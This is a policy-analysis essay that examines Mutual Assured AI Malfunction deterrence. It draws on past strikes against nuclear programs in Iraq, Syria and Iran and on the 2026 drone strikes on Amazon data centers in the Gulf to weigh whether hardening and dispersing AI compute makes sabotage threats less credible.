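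Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid delayed Iraq's bomb by as much as 15 years. Reiter thinks it caused no substantial delay. Much depends on how much plutonium the reactor would have made, and contemporary estimates differed eightfold. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, which gives these times:

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
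| Israel | 8 kg | 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, with French technicians on site every day. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it noticed.

After the raid, Iraq expanded the program and hid it. Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was gone, while other scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He adds that the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities,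 mask the heat the facilities gave off, and design buildings for quick repair.

The exact numbers may be unreliable. History News Network gives 12,000 scientists and technicians, citing Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear physicist. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, came to believe that Hamza exaggerated.

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense Reiter considers the best, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult. Reiter replies that Iraq had also not solved problems common to both kinds of bomb, such as the explosive lenses that compress the core. Using newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also pushed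 it onto a slower technical route. A decade after the attack, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

Her account is the most convincing because it explains both the program's growth and its slow progress. If she is right, the raid was much less decisive than its reputation suggests. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the secret program, and inspections and sanctions kept it from resuming. The bombs did destroy the reactor, but the loss was permanent because France declined to rebuild it, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay.

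### Syria's reactor

Syria relied on secrecy to protect its reactor, which North Korea had built, according to Duck of Minerva. Syria had not declared the reactor or buried the site. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in 2007, and Syria never replaced it.

*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, treats both raids as successes that delayed the programs for far longer than repairs would have taken. But it warns that Israel's enemies learned from the raids and built facilities that are harder to attack.

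Iraq tried again after its nuclear program was attacked, but Syria did not. In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the response depends on how advanced a program is. A state with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find another supplier. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, has more invested in the effort and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria fits the first description, although its civil war began in 2011, so no one can know what it would have done with more time. The United States and China both have thousands of people who know how to build frontier AI, so they look much more like the second kind of state.

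### Fordow and the strikes of 2025

Iran protected its nuclear program by putting facilities underground. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* describes the Fordow enrichment plant as inside a large mountain. Iran had also built enrichment halls below ground at Natanz and stored enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan.

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. It did most of the overall damage, according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, but had no bombs that could reach the deepest halls. The United States, which had such bombs, dropped 12 bunker-busters on Fordow on June 22. American intelligence agencies concluded that the strike severely damaged the plant and may have put it out of action. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reported in August 2026 that debris had still covered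 the tunnel entrances in mid-May.

Burial therefore protected Fordow from Israel's air force but not from that of the United States. An AI site that only one or two countries could destroy would be safe from most rivals, though perhaps not from the ones that matter most under MAIM.

Officials and experts have disagreed ever since about how long the strikes set Iran back:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency's first assessment was a few months, as Fortune (2025) reported. President Trump had said that the sites were "completely and fully obliterated".
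- American intelligence agencies later raised their estimate of the time Iran would need to build a bomb from three to six months to between nine months and a year, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme* (2026).
- The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (2026) describes an analysis of satellite images that gave Iran a low chance of completing a weapon even in one to two years.
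- James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters in 2026 that Iran could probably produce a bomb in less than a year, perhaps "substantially less".

The satellite study and the intelligence estimate disagree partly because they measure different things. The satellite study concentrates on weaponization, the work of turning uranium into a working bomb, which the strikes damaged heavily. The intelligence estimate covers the total time from a decision to build a weapon to a finished one, and it rose by between three and nine months. The midpoint, six months, is also the delay Delaney required of a successful attack on American AI.

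But the estimated technical delay begins only when Iran decides to build a bomb. By August 2026, 14 months after the first strikes, satellite images showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment or was rebuilding its centrifuge factories above ground. The pause had already lasted longer than the estimated delay. Iran probably expects its enemies to bomb anything it rebuilds, so much of the strikes' effect may come from the threat of more. To get the same result against an AI program, an attacker would need to be able to strike it repeatedly.

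### The uranium, the inspectors and the 2026 war

The strikes did not get rid of Iran's most valuable nuclear material. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That was less than 5% of its enriched uranium by weight but enough, with further enrichment, for about ten bombs. Most of it is in cylinders roughly the size of scuba tanks, some of which are probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. Diplomats told The Jerusalem Post that the tunnels seemed largely unharmed apart from the entrance.

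The Arms Control Association estimates that with that stockpile and about 100 advanced centrifuges, Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within weeks. Producing the stockpile had taken far more centrifuges. An AI model is also the compact product of an expensive process, but it presents an attacker with a harder problem, because a developer can keep copies in many places, while debris can trap a cylinder of uranium underground.

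The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. They mostly attacked conventional military targets but also damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and a heavy water plant. Two months later, American intelligence still estimated that Iran was nine months to a year from a bomb. Reuters suggested that slowing the program much further might require destroying or removing the enriched uranium.

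Inspectors have lost track of most of Iran's nuclear program. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

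Inspectors regained some access to Iran's nuclear facilities between the wars. By late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks had spared, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Since the second war began, they have had access only to the Bushehr power plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting that month.

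This is awkward for Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that deterrence will lead naturally to transparency. They expect wary states to accept inspections only if somebody can enforce the rules, and they see the threat of sabotage as the means of enforcement. The 2025 strikes on Iran led to an inspection agreement that lasted ten weeks. When the IAEA asked again for access, Iran replied that continuing threats made normal inspections impossible and that ending the threats would allow more cooperation. That excuse is convenient, and Iran had been restricting inspections since 2021. Iran also negotiated with Washington in February 2026 under the threat of another attack, and the war broke out two days after the last round of talks. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly say that the threat was carried out too soon, but Iran still gives them no example of attacks making a program more transparent.

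### Do attacks drive programs underground?

Iraq is the clearest example of a state that hid its nuclear program because of an attack. Reiter believes that other states, including North Korea and Iran, drew the same lesson from the strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor and scattered or concealed their own facilities.

Iran has also kept digging. In 2020, an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz. Iran blamed sabotage and announced a much deeper replacement in the nearby mountains. Construction continued after the June 2025 strikes, and by August 2026 Trump had repeatedly threatened the site but not attacked it. The Institute for Science and International Security found that Iran had cleared debris and strengthened defenses at several damaged sites, but it found little activity at the main enrichment sites.

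However, states that want a bomb have reasons to hide their programs even if nobody has attacked them. Iran concealed Natanz until opposition groups exposed it in 2002, and Syria hid its reactor from the beginning. Attacks seem to make concealment and burial more urgent, but they don't explain all of it. AI developers, by contrast, advertise their largest campuses to investors and customers, so an attack could change their behavior more than attacks changed the behavior of governments that were already keeping secrets.

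### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. Balents (2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, said drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. The National (2026) reported that businesses, banks and government bodies lost services.

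The buildings were above ground, and customers relied mainly on redundancy for protection. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers that back each other up if one has a fire or loses power. The Emirates region had three. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes knocked out two of them at once, which defeated backup plans that relied on other zones in the region. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of being offline, at least two of the three would be offline together only 0.03% of the time. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy targets the whole region, because the failures are no longer independent.

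Amazon's outlook got worse as the months passed:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| Early March | Recovery would be "prolonged" |
| April 30 | Restoring normal operations would take several months |
| September 15 | It could not restore data held only in one Emirates zone |

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the March statement. By the end of April, 31 services were still disrupted and AWS had suspended some billing, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. In September, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. AWS was still working on the other two Emirates zones.

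Most customers got their work running again somewhere else. Amazon said during the conflict that a large number were already operating from other parts of the world. A later AWS update (reproduced by StatusGator) says that most had restored backups or copied still-accessible data to other regions. But some had kept their only copy in the zone that AWS could not recover, and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that they lost that data permanently.

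Dispersal thus worked across regions but not within one. Amazon's customers moved to capacity that the company had elsewhere. A frontier developer could move its models abroad just as easily, but it would have much more trouble finding enough chips to continue its work. If it lost a gigawatt campus, it would have to take over a large share of someone else's computing capacity.

The long outage supports the proponents' claim that surface sites are vulnerable. Iranian drones alone put buildings out of service for more than six months, even though their owner, Amazon, planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure that year. But the outage is a poor estimate of how long a government in an AI race would take to rebuild, because Amazon had little reason to hurry expensive equipment back into range of Iranian weapons and could serve many of the same customers from abroad.

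### Changes in siting and protection

Publicly stated plans have changed less than one might expect. AWS says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure and remains committed to customers in the Emirates, though it has urged customers to leave the affected regions in the meantime. The Emirati government is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

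Balents reports that after the strikes, Iran's Revolutionary Guard listed dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies, which might now want better protection for them. She describes a Pentagon cloud contract meant to spread computing across many locations and keep it working in combat. In January, before the drones hit, the Pentagon's AI strategy had already called for computing at the edge of the battlefield, so the attacks cannot have started that trend. The Pentagon has not yet extended its planned missile defense system to AI data centers, a step Balents recommends.

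### How closely do the cases resemble frontier AI?

American AI, the hardest target for MAIM, differs from the earlier targets in several ways at once:

| Target | Sites | Burial | Replacement | Visibility before attack | Nuclear-armed country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | None | Never rebuilt; secret program instead | Open to inspectors | No |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor | None | Never rebuilt | Secret, but Israel found it | No |
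| Iran, 2025–26 | Three main complexes | Partial, some very deep | Little sign of rebuilding after 14 months | Mostly known | No |
| Gulf data centers, 2026 | Three facilities | None | Incomplete after six months | Known | No |
| American frontier AI | Dozens to hundreds | Almost none | New chips every month, new campuses in up to two years | Large sites obvious, small ones less so | Yes |

The nuclear raids are a limited guide to attacks on data centers because they involved far fewer sites than an attacker would have to destroy to eliminate most American compute. Israel needed one short mission against Iraq's reactor. Against Iran, two air forces that controlled the skies fought for 12 days and still left the uranium stockpile unaccounted for. China's compute is smaller in quantity and less visible than America's, so it may be more comparable to Iran's program, but attackers would not control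 Chinese skies.

The nuclear record is most likely to mislead about how easily a country could replace lost compute. Iraq depended on a supplier that refused to sell it a second reactor, and Iran's enemies destroyed centrifuge factories as well as centrifuges. As in the modeled attacks, destroying the compute the United States has today would not set it back for long unless the attacker also cut off new chips. China is more like Iraq, because much of its best hardware comes from foreign suppliers who could refuse to replace it. The Gulf attacks are better evidence about buildings, power and cooling, and suggest that damage to these could delay recovery even when chips are plentiful.

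After an attack on AI, rivals would probably be able to see less of the target's program, as happened in Iraq and Iran. They could still see a gigawatt campus from space, even if its government kept inspectors out, but they could much more easily lose track of the surviving models and chips. Inspectors in Iran at least know how much uranium they are looking for, whereas nobody outside an AI laboratory knows how many copies of a model it has made or how close the model is to doing research on its own.

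None of the five countries that suffered these attacks had nuclear weapons. The United States does, but Iran still attacked Amazon's property abroad during a war. American compute in other countries may therefore be easier to threaten than compute at home. The raids do not show how easily compute in a rival's homeland could be threatened.

One plan did target a future great power. Braut-Hegghammer notes that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program during the Cold War but did not. American officials discussed the idea before China's first nuclear test in 1964, when China could not yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. In her 2011 brief, she observed that states had struck enemies suspected of working toward a nuclear option, not adversaries about to get the bomb. That pattern has weakened, because Iran was much closer to a weapon when it was attacked in 2025 than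 Iraq or Syria had been. But MAIM would require a state to attack when its rival is close to success, and the rival it worries about most already has nuclear weapons.

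## Does the need for a larger attack make the threat unbelievable?

Governments might believe a rival's threat to disable a few data centers with little loss of life. Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that protected compute rules out an attack that small, and that nobody will believe a threat to do something much bigger to a country with nuclear weapons. No single critic makes the whole argument, but between them they supply these steps:

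1. To keep a rival from superintelligence, an attacker has to disable most of its compute. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can otherwise move its training elsewhere, and David Abecassis of MIRI warns that denial may be too weak to deter unless it nearly guarantees failure.
2. Disabling that much requires a large attack on the rival's homeland. Rehman and colleagues argued in March 2025 that neither the United States nor China could carry one out without nuclear weapons.
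3. Such an attack could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They expect a missile strike on a data center to be riskier still.
4. The rival's leaders therefore doubt that the attack will come. Rehman and colleagues consider the threat not credible, and Wildeford and Delaney add that a government unsure its attack would work can't threaten it convincingly.
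5. The threatener has to aim at something other than the AI project. Abecassis predicts this shift from denial to punishment, and considers it dangerous.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions, based partly on earlier work by Mazarr, one of the RAND critics. The last column of this table adds how protecting compute would probably affect each condition.

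| Condition | Abecassis's view of MAIM | Effect of protecting compute |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because a line at full automation leaves little margin | Little |
| The threatener can monitor the line | Doubtful, because AI abilities are hard to judge from abroad | Worse if sites are hidden |
| The threatener can communicate the line clearly | Doubtful, because progress is gradual | Little |
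| The threatener is believably capable | Doubtful, because sabotage delays a project without stopping it | Much worse |
| The threatener is believably willing | Doubtful for overt attacks, though an escalation ladder may help | Worse, because the attack has to be bigger |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | Doubtful, because the prize is so large | Worse, unless the threat includes punishment |
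| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could produce either caution or recklessness | Little |

Abecassis thinks the red lines are the main problem, so he would object to MAIM even if every data center were easy to attack. He would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or at the concentration of compute that frontier AI requires. Rivals could monitor either more easily than a model's abilities. Dispersal would complicate a limit on concentration, since a country could stay under it by spreading its chips around.

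### Weapons that can cross the Pacific

Few conventional weapons can reach the United States from China. The Marathon Initiative (2023), an American think tank, wrote that China could previously attack the US homeland essentially only with cyberattacks or strategic nuclear weapons, but that conventional strikes were now an especially worrying threat. Still, China would need far more capability to destroy hundreds of sites, many of which would need several hits, than to land some missiles on American soil.

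The United States is better placed to attack China. It can launch conventional weapons from bombers, ships and submarines, and China has less compute to destroy. But American forces would still have to get within range, and Chinese missiles already threaten them in the western Pacific, as the political scientist James Fearon notes in his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An American campaign against Chinese data centers might therefore have to begin with attacks on Chinese air defenses and missile forces, which would make it a general war from the first day.

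The RAND critics' claim that neither country could carry out such an attack is thus more convincing for China than for the United States. This weakens MAIM, because the most important threat is the one against the leader in AI. China has the most to fear from an American lead, but it also has the most trouble reaching American compute.

A country targeted with long-range missiles may also mistake them for nuclear ones. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to fire its DF-41 or DF-5B missiles at the United States in a way that Americans would recognize as non-nuclear. In the 2000s, Congress declined to fund a plan to put conventional warheads on some submarine-launched Trident missiles, largely because Russia might have mistaken a launch for a nuclear attack.

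Even if an attacker has enough conventional missiles to hit dispersed compute, firing that many raises the risk that the attack is mistaken for a nuclear one. An American president who sees one missile coming can wait to find out what it carries, since the country's nuclear forces would survive the hit. Several hundred missiles would look like an attempt to destroy those forces, and the president would have perhaps half an hour to decide how to respond. China could announce beforehand that the warheads were conventional, but this would help only if Washington believed it, and it would give the defenders time to prepare.

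### The electromagnetic pulse

An attacker could avoid having to locate each site by detonating a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. Delaney thinks a few such explosions could set American AI back by years, and that the United States probably could not intercept every missile.

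Nobody knows how much of a modern power grid or data center would survive, since most of the direct evidence comes from a few tests in the early 1960s. Shielded equipment underground might survive with little damage. But even a successful attack would do little to support MAIM. It would cut off power to hospitals and water systems across the country, and the United States would treat it as a nuclear attack. Delaney ranks it as the most severe of China's options. A government that can credibly threaten such an attack is already practicing ordinary nuclear deterrence.

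### Would a leader give the order?

A frightened government might still take an enormous risk. Let L be the harm it expects if its rival alone gets superintelligence, N the harm of a nuclear war, p the chance that an attack stops the project, and r the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. Very roughly, attacking makes sense when

p × L > r × N.

Suppose the government thinks nuclear war would be twice as bad as domination by its rival. If the attack has an 80% chance of stopping the project, the government should accept up to a 40% risk of nuclear war. If protected compute cuts that chance to 20%, it should accept at most a 10% risk. Protection also makes the necessary attack larger, which raises the risk of nuclear war. Whatever the true numbers are, the critics are right that protecting compute makes an attack less likely to be worthwhile.

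An attack could still make sense on these numbers. Even a 40% risk may not deter leaders. John F. Kennedy went ahead with the blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, though he reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. The proponents' argument depends heavily on L, because leaders who really expect permanent subjugation may be willing to run risks that look insane today.

Attacks on nuclear-armed countries also do not always bring nuclear retaliation. Ukraine has repeatedly struck targets inside Russia, including airfields. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fired missiles at each other's air bases in May 2025 and agreed to a ceasefire after four days. These cases make the third step of the critics' argument look less certain, but they are weak support for MAIM. India and Pakistan hit a small number of targets and neither was trying to cripple the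 other's most important industry, whereas a maiming attack big enough to defeat dispersal would do that.

Fearon's essay gives a different reason to doubt the order. He argues that even very advanced AI could not give a state high confidence of disarming a rival whose nuclear forces are well hidden and protected. The rival could then answer coercion on any sufficiently important matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. If so, L is much smaller than the proponents think, and the attack isn't worth making. The AI project's owner can likewise use nuclear risk to resist demands that it stop the project. But Karl Mueller of RAND, elsewhere in Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent could therefore attack anyway. Mueller also raises the possibility that China may be content to let Americans go first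 and then copy them, which would give it little reason to attack.

Leaders would also struggle to decide when to attack. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold for attacking, and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war. If the attacker waits for proof, the rival may already have a superintelligence that can stop the attack. Leaders would therefore have to order a large strike on ambiguous evidence, and their rivals know how reluctant they would be to do so.

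Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will change once governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also describe a bid for total dominance as the real aggression, which would make sabotage self-defense. Their reply is plausible for milder measures. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, observes that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. Stuxnet is an exception, but its target had no nuclear weapons.

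There is some support for the proponents in game theory. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other even though both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. The model is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by sabotaging no matter what the other does. That seems to describe hacking fairly well. A missile campaign that could end in nuclear war is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and both would rather swerve than crash. In that game, attacking is a good move only if the other side will yield.

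### Is a risk of attack enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as shaping what others believe about risk, so a threat can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out. Nuclear deterrence works this way. Nobody could be sure that an American president would risk New York to defend Berlin, but even a small chance was enough to make Moscow careful.

The reply works less well for denial. The earlier test of whether a bid is worth making assumed that the attack was sure to come. If a is the chance that the rival attacks at all, a state races when

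(1 − a × p) × V > C + a × H,

where V is again the value of the prize, C the cost of pursuing it, p the chance that an attack works and H any punishment that comes with it. With the earlier figures (V at 100, C at 10, attacks that succeed 95% of the time and no punishment), a state that was certain of being attacked stayed out. If it thinks there is only an 80% chance of an attack, its expected gain is 24, and it races. It would have to be about 95% sure of being attacked before it gave up.

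Now suppose the threat is pure punishment, such as nuclear war, with a loss of 5,000. A 2% chance of that gives the state an expected loss of 100, which cancels out the whole prize. Under denial, the state can lose only the prize and whatever it spent on the attempt, so denial has to be likely in order to deter, while punishment has no such limit. The claim that deterrence needs only risk therefore applies mostly to punishment, but proponents present MAIM mainly as denial.

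A cautious government would give up sooner than this arithmetic implies, but Abecassis also lists reasons leaders might accept more risk than usual, including fear of a rival's success and pressure at home. Governments may hesitate to restrain private AI companies if they think doing so would make them lose the race.

### Ambiguous lines

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. No rival has tested that line, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of NATO, which has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do to be shot down. Russia is probably still more careful than it would be if its aircraft faced no such risk.

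These are good answers to the complaint about vague lines, but they don't address the complaint about large attacks, because in both examples the threatener plainly has the weapons it needs. Russian pilots know that NATO can fire, even if they're unsure when it will. A government that wants to stop an AI project spread over hundreds of sites has to overcome doubts about its ability as well as its will.

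The American example also supports the other side. Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same nuclear policy as a reason for China not to hack American AI projects. If vague nuclear threats deter hackers from attacking the power grid, they may also deter them from attacking data centers. A supporter of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, accepts that a state could escape the regime by threatening all-out retaliation for any maiming attack. Such a threat would cost far less than burying a gigawatt of chips. The commenter calls this approach "effective hardening" and considers it plausible though destabilizing.

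### Small steps

An attacker can also take the milder steps of the escalation ladder before launching a large strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think each step shows a willingness to go further. Abecassis, usually a critic, agrees that this might remove some of the doubt about an attacker's will, since a government that has already acted several times is harder to dismiss as bluffing.

Theory supports this. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government may not be able to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war, but it can credibly take a step that makes war slightly more likely, because neither side fully controls what follows. If each step carries a 2% risk of nuclear war, ten steps carry a combined risk of about 18%, so the target may prefer to stop well before the tenth.

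The attacker runs the same risk, though, so the contest favors the side that cares more about the outcome and can tolerate the risk longer. Accidents can also cause escalation that neither side chose. *Against racing to AGI* warns that in a standoff over AI, as with nuclear weapons, there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". It adds that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so this is an objection to MAIM only if the alternative is safer.

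Small steps have another drawback when the target can protect its compute, because each one gives the target warning that worse may be coming. A government that has suffered two rounds of sabotage will copy its models to more places, spread out its chips and put its air defenses on alert. By the time the attacker is ready to use missiles, it may need many more of them. A large strike works best as a surprise, which is hard to achieve if the attacker has already used smaller steps to send a signal.

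Carrying out small attacks also does little to show that a state would carry out large ones. One commenter on Delaney's essay estimated a chance of about 95% that China would use the milder forms of sabotage, but only about 20% that it would escalate to direct strikes. If American leaders agree, they could see years of hacking and still conclude that China won't launch missiles. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

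### Delay and expense

The proponents' point that protecting a project slows it down was partly an answer to Rehman and colleagues, who had written that halting an AI program "would entail essentially the same costs" as a maiming attack. If the state loses the program either way, it might as well race and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

That objection overstates how much a state would give up by complying. The proponents mostly want states to give up intelligence recursion, and a state that did so would keep its data centers, its ordinary AI research and the income from both. A state that raced and lost could have its largest data centers wrecked. This difference gives states a reason to comply, but it shrinks as compute becomes easier to protect, because a state that races then has less to lose.

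Even a temporary delay could be worth causing for a country that is behind. If it trails by six months, setting the leader back a year could put it ahead. This weakens the first step of the critics' argument, because an attacker that only wants to catch up may not have to destroy most of the leader's compute. But an attacker such as China also has to avoid losing its own compute, and a single round of retaliation could leave it further behind than before.

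The threat is also less believable if an attack would only delay the rival. In the attacker's inequality, L stood for the harm of a rival's permanent dominance. Delaying that dominance by a year is worth much less than preventing it, but the risk of nuclear war is the same. A leader might accept a 10% chance of nuclear war to prevent conquest, but probably not to delay it by a year.

### Threatening something other than AI

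The escalation ladder of Hendrycks and colleagues ends with threats to assets unrelated to AI. A proponent can therefore argue that protecting compute does not defeat MAIM, because the threatening state can still target a navy, a port or an economy, none of which can be moved underground.

This reply abandons denial, at least for the part of the threat that is meant to deter. The project survives, and the target has to decide whether superintelligence is worth the harm the attacker will inflict. Such a threat may still deter, but it brings back problems that Hendrycks and Khoja had set aside when they distinguished MAIM from nuclear deterrence. They argued that sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who did it. Punishment, however, requires the target to know who is punishing it and for what, and to believe that the harm will end if it complies.

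The target can also retaliate. Successful sabotage at least weakens the rival, but an attacker that sinks ships or bombs ports faces an enemy whose AI project is still running. Forces that can survive a first attack become important again, although MAIM's proponents said it did not need them.

Choosing a suitable punishment is difficult too. Delaney mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars as forms of pressure that don't target AI. Most governments would believe a threat of sanctions, but the harm would be small compared with the permanent dominance that proponents say is at stake. Nuclear war would outweigh almost any gain, but few would believe a threat to start one over a research project. A useful punishment would have to fall between these extremes and grow with what the target expects to gain.

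Abecassis also considers using broader threats to make rivals accept inspections. The proponents suggest using the threat of sabotage for this, which he considers circular because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies. Threatening unrelated assets would avoid this problem, since those are easy to find. He says the idea appears to be unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that any transparency gained this way would need very careful checking. But he accepts that a state might have no better option short of war.

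### Delaney's odds with protected compute

Delaney estimates a 25% chance that MAIM works by multiplying three probabilities. The first is a 70% chance that China will fear American AI progress. Delaney expects Chinese leaders to follow that progress closely but is unsure whether they will take talk of superintelligence seriously. The second is a 60% chance that China will attack effectively, which weighs its determination to protect its sovereignty against its fear of escalation and the difficulty of breaking with normal practice. The third is a 60% chance that the United States will then back down because the public wants to avoid a world war. Delaney doesn't put this higher because American politics may be hawkish, Washington may think China is bluffing, and AI development may continue in protected or scattered data centers. Delaney calls the three claims "largely independent", but they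 don't need to be independent for the multiplication to work, because each later probability already assumes that the earlier claims are true.

Protection affects all three. The second claim combines the chance that China attacks with the chance that the attack causes a long enough delay. An 80% chance of an attack and a 75% chance of success would give Delaney's 60%. The right-hand column below is invented, and assumes that protection lowers those to 60% and 50%:

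| Claim | Delaney's estimate | With well-protected compute |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power | 70% | 75% |
| China attacks and causes a delay of at least six months | 60% | 30% |
| The United States backs down | 60% | 45% |
| All three | 25% | 10% |

China's fear rises slightly because it may see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. The figure for an American retreat is the hardest to judge. If China caused a six-month delay despite the protection, its attack must have been severe. That might persuade Washington to negotiate or compel it to retaliate.

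Other people's estimates differ a good deal. The reader who expected mild sabotage put the chance that China would be afraid at 90% and the chance that the United States would back down at 70%, which makes the total for mild sabotage about 60%. With a 20% chance of direct strikes, the total for those is about 13%, though the reader wrote 17%. Burying or scattering data centers would mostly affect the total for direct strikes. A second reader thought a 70% chance that China would be afraid was too high, because party leaders would find the idea of disempowerment by AI outlandish and their own technology companies would assure them that they were close behind.

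The 25% is not quite the probability that MAIM works, because it omits the most successful kind of deterrence, in which no attack is needed. Delaney notes that if Washington expected to be attacked and then to back down, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not visibly.

A government deciding whether to race should look mainly at the first two claims, because it would choose for itself whether to back down. On Delaney's figures, it faces a 42% chance of an attack that delays it by six months or more, or about 23% if its compute is protected. In the example of a prize worth ten times the cost of pursuing it, denial alone deterred only if the project had at least a 90% chance of failing outright. By that standard, the threat was too weak to deter even before the data centers were protected.

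## Does hardening AI compute prevent war or invite it?

Hendrycks and colleagues advise against hardening frontier AI data centers, because a rival that sees them going underground may decide to attack while it still can. Analysts at RAND recommend hardening, and expect a rival that can't destroy the compute to lose interest in trying. Both could be right about the same project, since the temptation to attack may grow during construction and fade once the protection is finished.

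### The case for staying exposed

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. They want something close to what Delaney calls normative MAIM, in which the United States and China improve their AI slowly and together because each knows the other could still intervene, a check that hardening would remove.

Hardening AI projects would divert resources from research, and Hendrycks and Khoja write that it would also provide "ample confirmation" of a rival's belligerent intentions. In their scenario, though, the rival has already ignored demands for transparency and several rounds of escalating sabotage, so almost anything it did next would look belligerent. A government that hardened its sites when tensions were low and invited inspectors in would give much less evidence of hostile intent. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to allow for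 this, since they object only to hardening that others could see as "a drastic escalation".

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that rivals could also sabotage an underground site during the years it takes to build. A supporter of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that a state could threaten to disable any project that tries to build a large underground data center. This would move the red line from AI research, which outsiders can hardly see, to excavation, which satellites can photograph. It would also give rivals years to respond instead of weeks or months.

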